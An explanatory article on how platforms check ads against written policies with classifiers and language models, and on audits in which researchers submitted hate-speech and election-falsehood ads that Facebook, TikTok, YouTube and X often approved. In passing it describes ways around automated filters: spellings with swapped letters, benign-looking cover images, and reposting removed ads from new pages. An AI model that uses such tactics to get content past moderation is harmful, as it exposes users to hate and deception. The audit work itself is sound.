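# Why automated policy classifiers pass adversarial content that humans would flag

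## How is content checked against a written policy?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, pictures and advertisements may appear on an online platform. Every large platform publishes a written policy stating what it forbids, and software now does most of the checking against that policy. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes an ad review system for Facebook, Instagram and its other services that "relies primarily on automated tools", with people reviewing some cases. Meta also warns advertisers that the process may not detect every violation.

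Platforms check content mainly with classifiers, which are models that score how likely a piece of content is to break a given rule. A platform may run many side by side, such as one for nudity, another for hate speech and another for fraud.

### One advertisement, from submission to screen

Suppose a shop wants to advertise mango-flavoured e-cigarettes on Facebook. Meta forbids ads that promote the sale or use of nicotine products, including e-cigarettes. It makes an exception for products that help people quit smoking, if the World Health Organization or the US Food and Drug Administration has approved them.

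A rule that short leaves open whether it covers a nicotine-free vape, or a seller who only hints that the device helps smokers quit. Platforms settle such questions in operational guidelines, which are longer internal instructions for reviewers on how to apply the written policy. Reviewers sometimes also get background on particular words. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of racial slurs, which one person may use as an attack and another, in a different setting, as self-empowerment.

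Before the mango ad arrives, reviewers have labeled thousands of older ads as violating or not. Engineers train a classifier by adjusting it until its scores match those labels as closely as possible, hoping it will treat new ads the way the reviewers treated the old ones. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes the company's enforcement AI as "modeled on human reviewers' decisions". Such a model learns the policy indirectly, through those decisions, so it can pick up the reviewers' mistakes along with their good judgement.

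When the shop submits its ad, review starts automatically, before the ad runs. Meta may look at the ad's images, video, text and targeting, and at the page it links to. Google also considers the account's history of violations. In a clarification of its review process, Google (2025) listed user complaints, consumer reviews and regulators' warnings among its sources. The same mango ad could therefore fare differently from a ten-year-old account with a clean record than from one opened that morning.

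Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two separate steps. One model predicts whether content is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person. The platform acts only if the model's score is above a threshold. With hypothetical thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95, a platform might reject every ad that scores above 0.95, send those between the two to a reviewer, and approve the rest. If the mango ad scores 0.65, it runs, even though the classifier rated it more likely than not to break the rule. When platforms choose these thresholds, they consider the honest advertisers they would otherwise block.

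Matching tools work alongside the classifiers and catch near-copies of material that the platform has already judged. Meta illustrates the difficulty with three pictures. The first shows a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the same false headline with a computer's menu bar across the top. In the third, two words have been changed, which makes the headline true. People can easily tell that only the third is true. A loose matching tool will remove the true headline along with the false ones, while a strict one will treat the screenshot as new and miss it.

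Meta typically reviews an ad within 24 hours, TikTok's *Ad Review FAQs* gives the same figure for most ads, and Google reviews most ads within one business day. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026), the company was reviewing most of its Responsive Search Ads instantly by the end of 2025. These ads mix and match an advertiser's headlines. An advertiser whose ad fails can edit it and try again, or ask Meta for another review. When a person makes the decision, Google uses the result to train later models.

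Approval is not final either. Meta can review an ad again at any time, including while it is running. TikTok's *Why some ads are rejected after they're approved* explains that TikTok can review an ad again when people hide, block or report it, and suspends the ad if it finds a violation. So a platform can approve the mango ad on Monday and take it down on Wednesday, after people have already seen it.

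### How ordinary posts differ

Luo, Qiao and colleagues (2024), who work at Google, write in *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* that the company must review every ad before it can reach the public. An ordinary post usually goes up immediately. Meta's software checks posts as they go up and removes a large share of violations early, often before anyone has seen them, but human review mostly comes later. Meta orders the reviewers' queue by severity, by how quickly people are sharing the content, and by how likely it is to violate the rules, so a mildly abusive post with forty readers will be far down the queue.

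Advertisements also involve money and an account that the platform can hold responsible. Meta may require extra verification from advertisers who behave suspiciously or sell in categories that attract scammers, and it can restrict the whole business account as well as the single ad. A platform therefore has more information about an ad than about a stranger's post, and it has time to review the ad before anyone sees it.

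Because ads are checked before they run, an approved ad reflects a decision, whereas a violating post that is still up may have scored low or may be waiting for a reviewer. The fixed checkpoint also makes test-advertisement audits possible. In these studies, researchers submit violating ads, record the decisions and withdraw the ads before anyone sees them. Such an audit tests only the initial check and cannot show whether user complaints or a later review would have caught the ads.

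### From trained classifiers to language models

The set-up described so far trains a classifier on reviewers' labels, so somebody has to label a fresh set of examples when the rule changes. Luo and colleagues say that such methods often struggle to keep up with the volume of ads and with changing guidelines.

A large language model can take the policy itself as input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a basic setup in which the prompt combines an instruction, a policy and a piece of content, and the model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. The platform can then change the rule simply by changing the prompt, but it still has to choose a threshold for that probability.

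Cost at first limited the use of language models to check content against a written policy. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups similar ads into clusters, has a language model review one ad from each, and copies its verdict to the rest. This cut the number of reviews more than a thousandfold, and the system still found twice as much violating material as an older model. However, one wrong verdict spreads to a whole cluster.

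In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement across its apps, rely less on outside contractors, and keep people for the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. Meta reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the written rules will stay the same and that each system must consistently beat current methods before it replaces them.

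*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing the Financial Times, says that AI was handling half of Meta's content-review tasks by June, with a target of 90% by the end of the year. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 interpreted the same report more narrowly in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), saying that human review might fall by more than 90% for certain types of content.

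A model given a written policy may not follow it. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that rules in a prompt cannot govern a model's behaviour absolutely. They discuss gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. An explanation can cite the right rule even when the label is wrong. The date of an audit also matters, because studies from 2021 and late 2026 may have tested quite different systems.

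### Counting the mistakes

A review system can go wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is content that breaks the policy and gets through. A wrongful removal, or false positive, is content that follows the policy and that the platform blocks or takes down. Here is an invented batch of 100 advertisements, ten of which break the rules:

| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 6 | 4 (misses) | 10 |
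| Follows the policy | 2 (wrongful removals) | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Recall is the share of all violating content that the system catches, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of removed content that broke the policy, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Raising one tends to lower the other. If the platform lowers its threshold, it might block 9 of the 10 violating ads but also 15 honest ones, which would raise recall to 90% and reduce precision to about 38%.

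Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is much less useful. The system in the table gets 94 of 100 right, but a system that approved everything would get 90, and its accuracy would be even higher if violations were rarer.

Prevalence measures something else, namely what people actually saw. It is the estimated share of content views that are views of violating content. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who work at Pinterest, give the exact form for a single day:

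prevalence = (C₁Y₁ + C₂Y₂ + …) ÷ (C₁ + C₂ + …)

C is the number of views an item received that day, and Y is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. If the 92 approved ads collect 10,000 views and the four misses account for 50 of those, prevalence is 0.5%. If one of the four becomes popular and the misses account for 1,000 of the 10,000 views, prevalence rises to 10%, but recall is still 60%.

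Platforms can't label everything, so they estimate prevalence from a sample. Violations are rare enough that a simple random sample may contain hardly any. To find more of them, Pinterest samples more heavily from items that many people saw or that its safety models rate as risky, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A language model labels the sample using the policy text, and people check some of its labels. Measured prevalence tends to be low. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16% of views, or roughly one view in 650.

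All of these measures depend on knowing which ads break the policy. If the platform takes its reviewers' labels as the truth, recall measures how well the classifier agrees with the reviewers, who may themselves have strayed from the published rules. Enforcement fidelity, a stricter standard, is how closely a platform's decisions match those that informed readers reach by carefully applying its written policy.

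### Plain violations and disguised ones

Adversarial content is violating content that someone made to test a review system or get past it. The two purposes tend to produce different material.

A researcher running a test can make the violation explicit. The mango ad would then include a photograph of the device, the word "nicotine" and a price. Anyone who had read the policy would reject it in a few seconds.

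A seller who wants the ad to run has every reason to hide its purpose. The picture might show a bowl of fruit beside a puff-of-smoke emoji, with the real offer behind a link. Meta's March announcement mentions drug sellers and scammers who keep changing their tactics, and code words and emoji whose meanings vary by region. One of Meta's test systems detected a fake sporting-goods shop from the combination of a genuine logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. In October, MediaPost's *Meta: We're Using AI To Fight Child Sex Abuse Ads* (2026) reported that Meta was using a new language model to find "seemingly benign" ads that it strongly suspects of covertly leading people to illegal content.

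The boundary between deliberately disguised and ordinary language is not always sharp. A classifier can fail to interpret a slang term that was rare in its training data, even when people use the term every day with no intention of hiding anything.

A missed violation is stronger evidence of a fault in the review process when the ad is explicit than when it is disguised. A system that passes a disguised ad may have learned the rule well enough but failed to recognise what was being sold, and a human reviewer without the right background might have approved the ad too. If the ad names the forbidden product and quotes a price, disguise cannot explain the miss, so the fault must lie in the review process, perhaps in the labels, in how well the model processes the language, or in a threshold set too high for the ad's score to trigger action.

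## What happened when researchers submitted advertisements that broke the rules?

In March 2022 Global Witness, a campaign group based in London, submitted eight advertisements in Burmese to Facebook. Each contained hate speech, copied from a United Nations report, against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Facebook approved all eight, as The Diplomat's *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims* (2022) recounts. Over the next two and a half years Global Witness ran the same kind of test in nine more countries and on three more platforms. Amnesty International and the corporate-accountability group Ekō have also used the method, most recently in Brazil in 2026.

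### From a real post to a test advertisement

The researchers usually base their test advertisements on things people have really said. For a test in Ethiopia during its civil war, the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen collected twelve of the worst examples of Amharic hate speech from Facebook. According to Global Witness' *Now is the time to kill*, equal numbers attacked each of the country's three main ethnic groups. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, Global Witness and a team at New York University tested false claims about voting. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S* explains that they took these claims from themes that federal agencies and civil society groups had identified.

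The researchers check each example against the platform's published rules and make sure the wording is clear. For a South African test in December 2023, Global Witness tidied the language and grammar of real abuse of women journalists. The group avoided code words in its 2022 tests, but in the US in 2024 it replaced letters with numbers and symbols, a common trick for getting past text filters (Ortutay, 2024, *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation*).

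The researchers then turn the text into an ad. In Ethiopia the ad was an image of the words on a plain background, in South Africa the words appeared over video footage, and in Germany Ekō added AI-generated pictures. The researchers schedule the ad for a future date so that they can cancel it after the platform's decision and before it runs.

Meta also requires political advertisers to confirm their identity and add a "paid for by" disclaimer. Global Witness did neither for a Brazilian test in August 2022. Fortune's *Facebook failed to catch blatant misinformation in ads* (2022) reported that Global Witness placed the ads from Nairobi and London and did not use a Brazilian payment method. Facebook therefore had two reasons to reject each ad, the false claim and the broken advertiser rules, so a rejection in an election test does not prove that the system detected the false claim.

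Researchers use ads mainly because they can test the review without publishing hate speech. Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023) gives a second reason. Meta has said it holds ads to an "even stricter" standard than ordinary posts, so the group infers that Meta would be even less likely to detect the same words in a post. That may be true of the first automatic check, but users can also report posts. The ad review approved all twelve of the Ethiopian examples, even though people had reported every one when it first appeared as a post and seven had since disappeared from Facebook.

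### The results

The table shows how many violating ads each platform passed. Global Witness ran all the tests except the last two, often with local partners. The Irish Times' *Hateful ads submitted to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved by platforms* and RTÉ's *TikTok approved election disinformation ads targeting Ireland* (2024) reported the two Irish tests. Swindle reports Ekō's results in *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election*. A dash means the platform was not part of the test.

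| Test | Advertisements | Facebook (Meta) | YouTube | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, March 2022 | 8 hate speech, Burmese | 8 | – | – | – |
| Ethiopia, 2022 | 12 hate speech, Amharic; then 2 more | 12; then 2 | – | – | – |
| Kenya, 2022 | 20 hate speech, half Swahili and half English; then 2 more | 20, some after edits; then 2 | – | – | – |
| Norway, 2022 | 12 hate speech and disinformation, 9 Norwegian and 3 English | 12 | – | – | – |
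| Brazil, August 2022 | 10 election falsehoods, Portuguese | 10 | – | – | – |
| Brazil, September 2022 | The same 10; 10 new ones | 4; 5 | – | – | – |
| US midterms, October 2022 | 20 election falsehoods, half English and half Spanish | 5; 7 on a repeat | 0 | 18 | – |
| Brazil, October 2022 | The newer 10 again | 5 | All | – | – |
| US, November 2022 | 20 death threats to election workers, half English and half Spanish | 15 | Account suspended | Account suspended | – |
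| Brazil, January 2023 | 16 calls for violence and death threats, Portuguese | 14 | 0 | – | – |
| Ireland, February 2023 | 10 hate speech, English | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| South Africa, June 2023 | 38 hate speech, in English, Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu | 36 | 38 | 38 | – |
| South Africa, December 2023 | 40 hate speech, in the same four languages | 40 | 40, of which 21 "limited" | 40 | 38 "scheduled" |
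| India, 2024 | A set of election falsehoods | – | All | – | – |
| Ireland, June 2024 | 16 election falsehoods, English | – | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| UK, 2024 | 4 election falsehoods, English | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| US, October 2024 | 8 election falsehoods and threats, English in disguised spelling | 1 | 4, none publishable without ID | 4 | – |
| Germany, February 2025 | 10 hate speech, German | 5 | – | – | 10 "scheduled" |
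| Brazil, 2026 | 14 election falsehoods and 1 neutral ad, Portuguese | 8 | – | – | – |

### Plain wording did not stop the ads

Global Witness submitted 56 ads to Facebook in Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kenya and Norway, including two later ads in Ethiopia and two follow-ups in Kenya. Facebook eventually approved all of them. Some called for killing people of a particular ethnicity, and others denied that such people were human. Anyone who could read the language of an ad would have understood it easily.

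Facebook objected to some of the Kenyan ads in English, but for bad grammar and swearing. Nation's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech* reports that there were three. Meta invited Global Witness to revise them, and the group made minor grammar corrections and removed the swear words. Facebook then approved the ads with the hate speech still in them. So Facebook's review could process English well enough to apply one of its rules, but it missed the far more serious violation in the same ads.

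The disguised ads of October 2024 did no better than the plain ones. Facebook approved one of eight. Two years earlier, it had approved five of twenty plainly worded election ads in one run and seven in another, so disguise was clearly not necessary for approval. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of disguise, because Global Witness had changed the claims as well as the spelling, and Meta had had two years to improve its systems.

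The platforms also missed different ads. For the 2022 midterms, the researchers sent identical ads to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. TikTok rejected only the claim that people had to be vaccinated against Covid to vote, in both English and Spanish. Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads* reports that Facebook accepted that claim. TikTok bans political ads, but it approved ads stating that votes in the primaries would automatically count in the midterms. YouTube rejected every ad, which shows that a large platform could stop them with the methods it had in 2022.

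### One company, two countries

In Brazil the same month, YouTube approved every election ad that Global Witness submitted, although the false claims were very similar to those in the US ads, all of which it rejected. This is one of the more informative comparisons in the series because the company, month and subject were the same, but it is not perfectly controlled. YouTube rejected half of the US ads within a day, then rejected the rest a few days later and banned the channel that hosted them. Once it distrusted the account, it may not have assessed every remaining ad separately.

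Facebook rejected at least some ads in each US test, in English and in Spanish, but none for hate speech in Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kenya or Norway. It passed the English ads in Kenya and Norway too, so a shortage of data in the local language cannot be the whole explanation. Global Witness concludes that Meta puts more effort into moderation in the US. That is plausible, but the ads also covered different subjects, which may explain some of the apparent gap between countries. Facebook passed nine of ten English ads containing death threats in the US, and death threats are closer to the incitement in the Kenyan ads than a wrong election date is.

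TikTok's record also varied by topic. It approved 18 of the 20 ads with falsehoods about the midterms, but later suspended the account that submitted the death threats. The platforms ranked differently in the two tests.

By mid-2024, Global Witness (2024) was reporting more enforcement in Europe and the US than in Africa, Asia and South America. In the UK, TikTok and YouTube rejected all the group's ads or suspended the accounts behind them. Earlier that year in India, YouTube had approved every election ad that the group submitted with the digital-rights organisation Access Now. Meta also approved AI-illustrated ads in India that called for the killing of Muslims and the execution of an opposition leader, according to Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024).

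The regional pattern has exceptions. Facebook passed every ad in Norway, and in Ireland in February 2023 the three platforms together passed 28 of 30. Those were hate-speech tests, while the good results in Ireland and the UK in 2024 came from election ads. In South Africa, Global Witness (2023) found that Facebook rejected one ad in English and Afrikaans but approved it in Xhosa and Zulu. However, the platforms passed nearly every ad in all four languages.

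### When the testers came back

Telling a platform about its mistakes did not always prevent new ones. After Meta admitted that it should not have approved the Ethiopian ads, Global Witness waited a week and submitted two new ads. Facebook approved both within hours. After hearing about the test in Kenya, Meta published a statement about its election preparations and then approved two more ads.

Facebook did better in Brazil. *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on repeated failures by Meta* (2023), by Global Witness and NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, describes four rounds of tests. In August 2022, Facebook approved all ten election ads. Meta then announced that it would prohibit ads questioning the legitimacy of the election, though Global Witness found that an existing policy already did so. In September, the group resubmitted the ten ads from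 a new account, and Facebook approved four.

Facebook might have done better on the old ads only because it had learned to recognise them. After the Kenyan test, the Meta executive Nick Clegg wrote in a letter that outside pressure had helped the company's teams improve their AI systems so they could find "the same or similar content" more easily. Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022) quotes the letter. In Brazil, however, Global Witness also submitted ten ads that Facebook had never seen, and Facebook stopped five of them. Matching against the August ads is unlikely to explain this, unless the new ads were very similar to the old ones.

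The group submitted the newer ten again in October. Facebook passed five, as before, but not the same five. Results also varied in the US midterm test. When the researchers repeated it two days later from a different account, approvals fell from three to two in English and rose from two to five in Spanish. A classifier with fixed settings would normally give the same answer to identical input. Meta may have updated its system in the meantime, weighed the new account differently or sent some ads to a human reviewer. Whatever the reason, a change of one or two ads between rounds is too small to count as progress or decline.

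The change by 2024 was larger, and Global Witness said the companies, especially Facebook, had improved since its 2022 US test. In Brazil, YouTube approved none of the January 2023 ads and suspended the accounts, Ars Technica reported. This seems to be a much earlier improvement, but those ads called for violence against the government and threatened voters, and YouTube had already stopped death threats in the US. Nobody resubmitted the October falsehoods to see whether YouTube would catch them this time.

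The newest test, Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), returned to Facebook before the October 2026 presidential election. Its researchers studied Portuguese-language conversations on Facebook and X, then wrote fourteen false ads and one neutral one. Seven of the false ads gave wrong information about things like when or how to vote, and the other seven made misleading claims about candidates and electoral institutions. The researchers submitted all fifteen ads from London through an account whose identity they had not confirmed.

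One of the ads in the test told people not to vote so that the military could take power if turnout fell below half. Facebook approved eight of the false ads. It held the other six, along with the neutral ad, because they appeared to be political and the account had not confirmed its identity. The hold did not depend on an ad being false, since it also applied to the neutral ad. Facebook had recognised the subject of the seven ads, but its notices gave no sign that it had noticed the false claims in six of them. Some or all of those six might have run if the account had been verified.

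Facebook approved eight of the fourteen ads, a smaller share than the ten of ten it approved in August 2022, but the ads were different. The share could also have fallen because Facebook got better at spotting political subjects, even if it got no better at detecting falsehoods. Meta had said in March 2026 that it was introducing more advanced AI for enforcement, but the test could not show which system reviewed the ads.

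### What counts as an approval

Approval does not mean the same thing on every platform. In South Africa in December 2023, YouTube approved 40 ads but gave 21 of them a "limited" status after an automated review, meaning it considered them suitable only for some audiences. This suggests that the system had detected a problem in about half of the ads it approved.

X's results are harder to interpret. The South African ads stayed marked as "scheduled", so Global Witness investigated by publishing three harmless ads full of spelling mistakes. X ran all three for a day, but publishing them seemed to trigger a review, after which X halted two of the hate-speech ads. A scheduled ad on X may therefore be one that the company has not reviewed yet. That casts doubt on Ekō's finding that X approved all ten ads in Germany, since X scheduled them instantly, whereas Meta took up to 12 hours to decide.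 However, X rejected all sixteen Irish election ads in 2024, so it evidently can stop ads before they run.

YouTube approved four of the ads in the US in 2024, but it asked the testers for more identification and paused their account when they did not provide it. It is unknown whether the ads would have run after an identity check.

These tests also measure only how many rule-breaking ads a platform approves. A platform that blocked every ad mentioning an election would get a perfect score, while also blocking ads from honest campaigns and voter-registration drives. To measure those wrongful rejections, researchers would have to submit a matching set of ads that follow the rules. Amnesty's single neutral ad is a small step towards that.

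### How the companies replied

The companies have often agreed with the researchers that the ads broke the rules. Meta said that the Ethiopian ads "shouldn't have been approved in the first place", and also acknowledged violations in South Africa and Germany. TikTok agreed that its South African and Irish ads broke the rules, but blamed human moderators for approving them. These admissions matter because the researchers had chosen the ads and interpreted the policies themselves. Google rarely answered, but it said of the October 2022 test in Brazil that YouTube had reviewed the ads and "removed those that violated our policies". Anchorage Daily News' *How Facebook and TikTok are helping push Stop the Steal in Brazil* (2022) noted that YouTube had approved them all.

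Meta's most common objection is that the samples are very small and do not represent the ads it reviews. They are small, but even a small sample can rule some things out. If Facebook caught half of all such ads and judged each one independently, it would approve eight in a row about once in 256 tries. Ads from the same account on the same subject are not fully independent, so the real odds are less extreme, but Facebook approved every ad in tests in several countries, which is still hard to attribute to chance. Global Witness adds that larger tests would require many more Facebook accounts, which Meta does not allow.

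The second half of the objection is stronger. The researchers picked extreme examples, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of all violating ads Facebook misses, or how many violating ads people see. Global Witness considers this irrelevant because a working system should catch extreme examples. It also argues that real violations would be harder to detect than its own plain ones. That is reasonable for disguised ads, but a real advertiser may be easier to catch because of a suspicious payment history or complaint record, which a new test account lacks.

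Meta also said it had removed 140,000 posts from Facebook and Instagram for election interference around Brazil's previous election, and rejected 250,000 unauthorised political ads. The share of violating material it caught is unclear because the total amount is unknown.

After the death-threat test, Meta claimed that it handled incitement better than other platforms. The results contradict this, at least for these ads, because Facebook approved 15 of the 20 while YouTube and TikTok suspended the testers' accounts. When Global Witness asked for evidence, Meta sent two quotations from outside experts, neither about how well Facebook detected threats. According to one, the most aggressive statements were on fringe networks such as Gab and Parler, and according to the other, TikTok had less staff and experience than Meta.

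None of the test advertisements went live, a point stressed in several replies, but only because the researchers cancelled the approved ones. This is therefore not evidence that the platforms would have stopped them.

Meta's remaining reply is that it can check ads again after approving them, which researchers cannot test with ads they have withdrawn. In Germany, Meta rejected five of Ekō's ten ads as possibly political, not as hateful. It also said that its systems had "detected and disabled the advertiser's page" before it knew of Ekō's research. If this is true, a check on the advertiser succeeded after the check on the ads had failed. Ekō's results do not contradict Meta's claim, and only Meta has the records that would show when it acted and why. Account checks did less well in the 2022 midterm test. When the researchers published their findings, Facebook had suspended only one of their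 three dummy accounts, and it had done so after they deleted the ads.

Ads that reached the public give some idea of how well the later checks work. In Meta's public ad library, NetLab found 160 ads about Brazil's electoral system that ran between late June and the end of July 2022, 27 of which attacked the system. After the January 2023 riots in Brasília, it found another 185 ads that disputed the election result, attacked the electoral process or encouraged anti-democratic demonstrations.

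## What do violating advertisements and posts that actually ran show?

Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the European Union on 6 October 2025, two weeks after Google. Both companies chose to ban the ads rather than meet the detailed transparency and targeting requirements that a new EU regulation was about to impose. Hungary was six months away from a parliamentary election, and researchers there could search Meta's public Ad Library for political ads that ran despite the ban. Unlike test advertisements, these ads also faced user reports and any later review by Meta.

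### Ninety-four ads for nine videos

The National Resistance Movement, a pro-government group founded in November 2024, quickly became one of Hungary's largest advertisers and kept advertising after the ban. Between 10 October 2025 and 15 February 2026, it launched 94 Facebook ads for nine AI-generated videos. *The Houdini Ads*, by Krekó and Molnár, reports that Meta eventually labelled 89 of them political. By then the group had spent at least 56 million forints (about €148,000) on them. The exact sum is unknown because Meta publishes spending only in ranges, and only for ads it has labelled political.

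One of the videos showed Péter Magyar, leader of the opposition party Tisza, muttering incoherently in a straitjacket. Another was a cartoon in which a fox warns animals on the banks of the river Tisza about a property tax. A reviewer who knew nothing about Hungarian politics might have taken the cartoon for a children's story, though the straitjacket video was much harder to misread.

Although 95% of the ads were labelled, much of the labelling came late. An earlier study with the same main title, *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025), examined the first 76 ads as they stood on 4 December. Meta had taken down 47, of which ten had been active for less than an hour and eighteen had run for at least a week. Six ads for a video published on 28 November ran for their full week without interruption.

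Just before Christmas the group ran seven ads for a video in which a "Tisza Santa Claus" brings a family harmful gifts. Meta labelled all seven as political only after the campaign had ended, according to *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026). A label applied that late makes the spending public, but it can't reduce the number of people who saw the ads.

The four most popular videos had 28 million, 17 million, 10 million and 10 million views, in a country of fewer than ten million people. Comparable videos without paid promotion had between 14,000 and 57,000 views. Meta caught 89 of the 94 ads, but people had already watched many of them by the time it acted, so its catch rate was far lower when measured by views.

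### Thirty versions of one video

On 31 October the group published a video in which Magyar and a former army chief break into a young couple's home and take the man away to be a soldier. It advertised the video in 30 versions that differed only in target audience. Hunyadi and colleagues found that by 4 December Meta had labelled 21 versions as political and left nine unlabelled.

Near-duplicate ads can reveal errors even if a platform disputes the researchers' reading of the rules, which audits usually depend on. Meta labelled 21 of 30 near-duplicate video ads as political and left the other nine unlabelled. At least nine of those decisions were wrong, because Meta either missed nine political ads or wrongly labelled 21 that weren't political. Some rules do depend on the audience, since a beer ad might be acceptable for adults and forbidden for teenagers, but a video attacking an opposition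 leader is political whoever watches it.

The split of 21 and nine later changed. By mid-February only five of the group's 94 ads were still unlabelled, so Meta must have labelled at least four of the nine by then.

In another Hungarian case, Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) tracked four Facebook pages in *The Enforcement Gap*. Unidentified people ran the pages, which all targeted a single constituency. On 6 February, one page, Not Our War, launched ten ads for a 38-second AI-generated video about a father who is conscripted and killed. The ads had the same content, settings and target audience. Meta removed five within two to four days for violent content and let the other five run until 23 February.

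The same video had already run for two weeks in January without any response. After the removals for violence, the people behind the page released a shorter cut that opened with an ultrasound scan instead of a helicopter being shot down. From late February, Meta repeatedly removed the video for being political, which no edit could fix, so they went back to the original.

Google also classified ads inconsistently. It put two ads with the text "The West's puppets want to raise taxes" under different topics, "Beauty and Personal Care" and "Arts and Entertainment".

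Comparing near-duplicates will not reveal every mistake. If the October video was political, a system that approved all 30 versions would have been wrong every time, but the comparison would have shown no inconsistency. The comparison also doesn't show why versions got different decisions. Meta's review considers targeting, so a different audience might have pushed some versions' scores over the threshold. Viewers may also have reported only some versions.

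### Removed one day and back the next

Another of the four pages, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), ran 121 ads for five videos between 20 February and 10 April 2026. Meta classified every ad as political and repeatedly stopped ads, yet the page had at least one running on each of those 50 days. In 111 of 116 cases, when one ad ended, another for the same video started that day or the next. The Ad Library does not always distinguish an expired ad from a removed one, so some of the ads may have reached their scheduled end.

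A video about a soldier and his wife is a clearer example, because the Ad Library gives the reason its ads were removed. By 28 February, Meta had removed ten ads that Not Our War ran for the video, classing them as political. That same day, a page created on 27 February began advertising the same video. Its ad ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 accounts, in a constituency with about 76,000 registered voters. Matching tools are meant to catch copies of material that Meta has already judged. Meta may not have compared new ads with removed political ones, or it may have compared them and missed the match.

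Meta got stricter with Not Our War over time. It removed one of the 70 ads the page launched in January, 175 of the 233 from February and 65 of the 76 from March. Political Capital, a Budapest institute that took part in all of these Hungarian studies, concluded after the election that both companies' filters had improved since the ban (*Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era*, 2026). It also found that Meta's second review of running ads seemed more thorough than its first, although Meta often removed one version of an ad and left an identical one up for longer.

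Most of the big political advertisers had disappeared from both platforms, so the ban clearly had an effect. It is harder to say how complete the ban was, because researchers can count the ads that ran, but only the companies know how many they blocked beforehand. The researchers also concentrated on advertisers that were already getting around the ban, so their figures can't be used to estimate the share of all Hungarian political ads that got through.

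Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reports that 14 of the governing party's 106 constituency candidates ran a total of 162 political ads in January. It is unknown how many of the other 92 tried to advertise and failed.

### Ads from sources that Meta already knew

Meta announced in June 2025 that it was building new technology to detect ads for "nudifier" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The news outlet Indicator counted at least 11,336 such ads on Meta's platforms from February 2026 onwards. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action against 1,616.

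More than half of the ads, 5,909, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have caught many of these by checking the web address or advertiser against a list, without improving how its models interpret pictures. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reports never reached the ad review system or whether Meta had commercial reasons for leniency. Meta told Indicator that it would review the ads and that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around moderation. Adapted tactics could explain why new websites got through, but they are a weaker explanation for the websites already reported to Meta.

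Indicator's total includes only the ads it found. If ads that Meta missed were also harder for journalists to find, the true removal rate would be below 85.7%. If Meta blocked many other violating ads before they ran, its overall performance would be better than the figure suggests.

Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 such ads on Facebook and Instagram that year. Meta removed about 150 within hours of receiving the findings, but dozens more ran over the following days.

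### What happened when people reported scams

Between December 2025 and March 2026, consumer groups in 13 European countries reported 893 ads that they suspected of being financial scams. The platforms removed 27% of the ads in response and rejected or ignored 52% of the reports, according to BEUC's *Consumer groups file complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google* (2026). BEUC is the umbrella organisation for European consumer groups. The remaining ads had already gone when the platform came to review them, as the breakdown in BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026) shows:

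| Platform | Ads reported | Removed after the report | Report rejected | Report ignored | Gone before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 503 | 146 | 216 | 90 | 51 |
| TikTok | 360 | 79 | 74 | 73 | 134 |
| Google | 30 | 18 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 893 | 243 | 297 | 168 | 185 |

Counting the 185 ads that were already gone, 48% came down, not 27%. Some of those 185 may have been removed by a platform's own checks, which would count in its favour, but BEUC's figures do not separate them by cause. TikTok's result depends heavily on how these ads are treated, because 134 of its 360 reported ads were already gone.

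The platform rejected 297 reports, replying that it did not consider the ads fraudulent. Deciding whether the platform or the consumer groups were right would require examining each ad and the business behind it. The 168 ignored reports are simpler to judge because the platform gave no decision.

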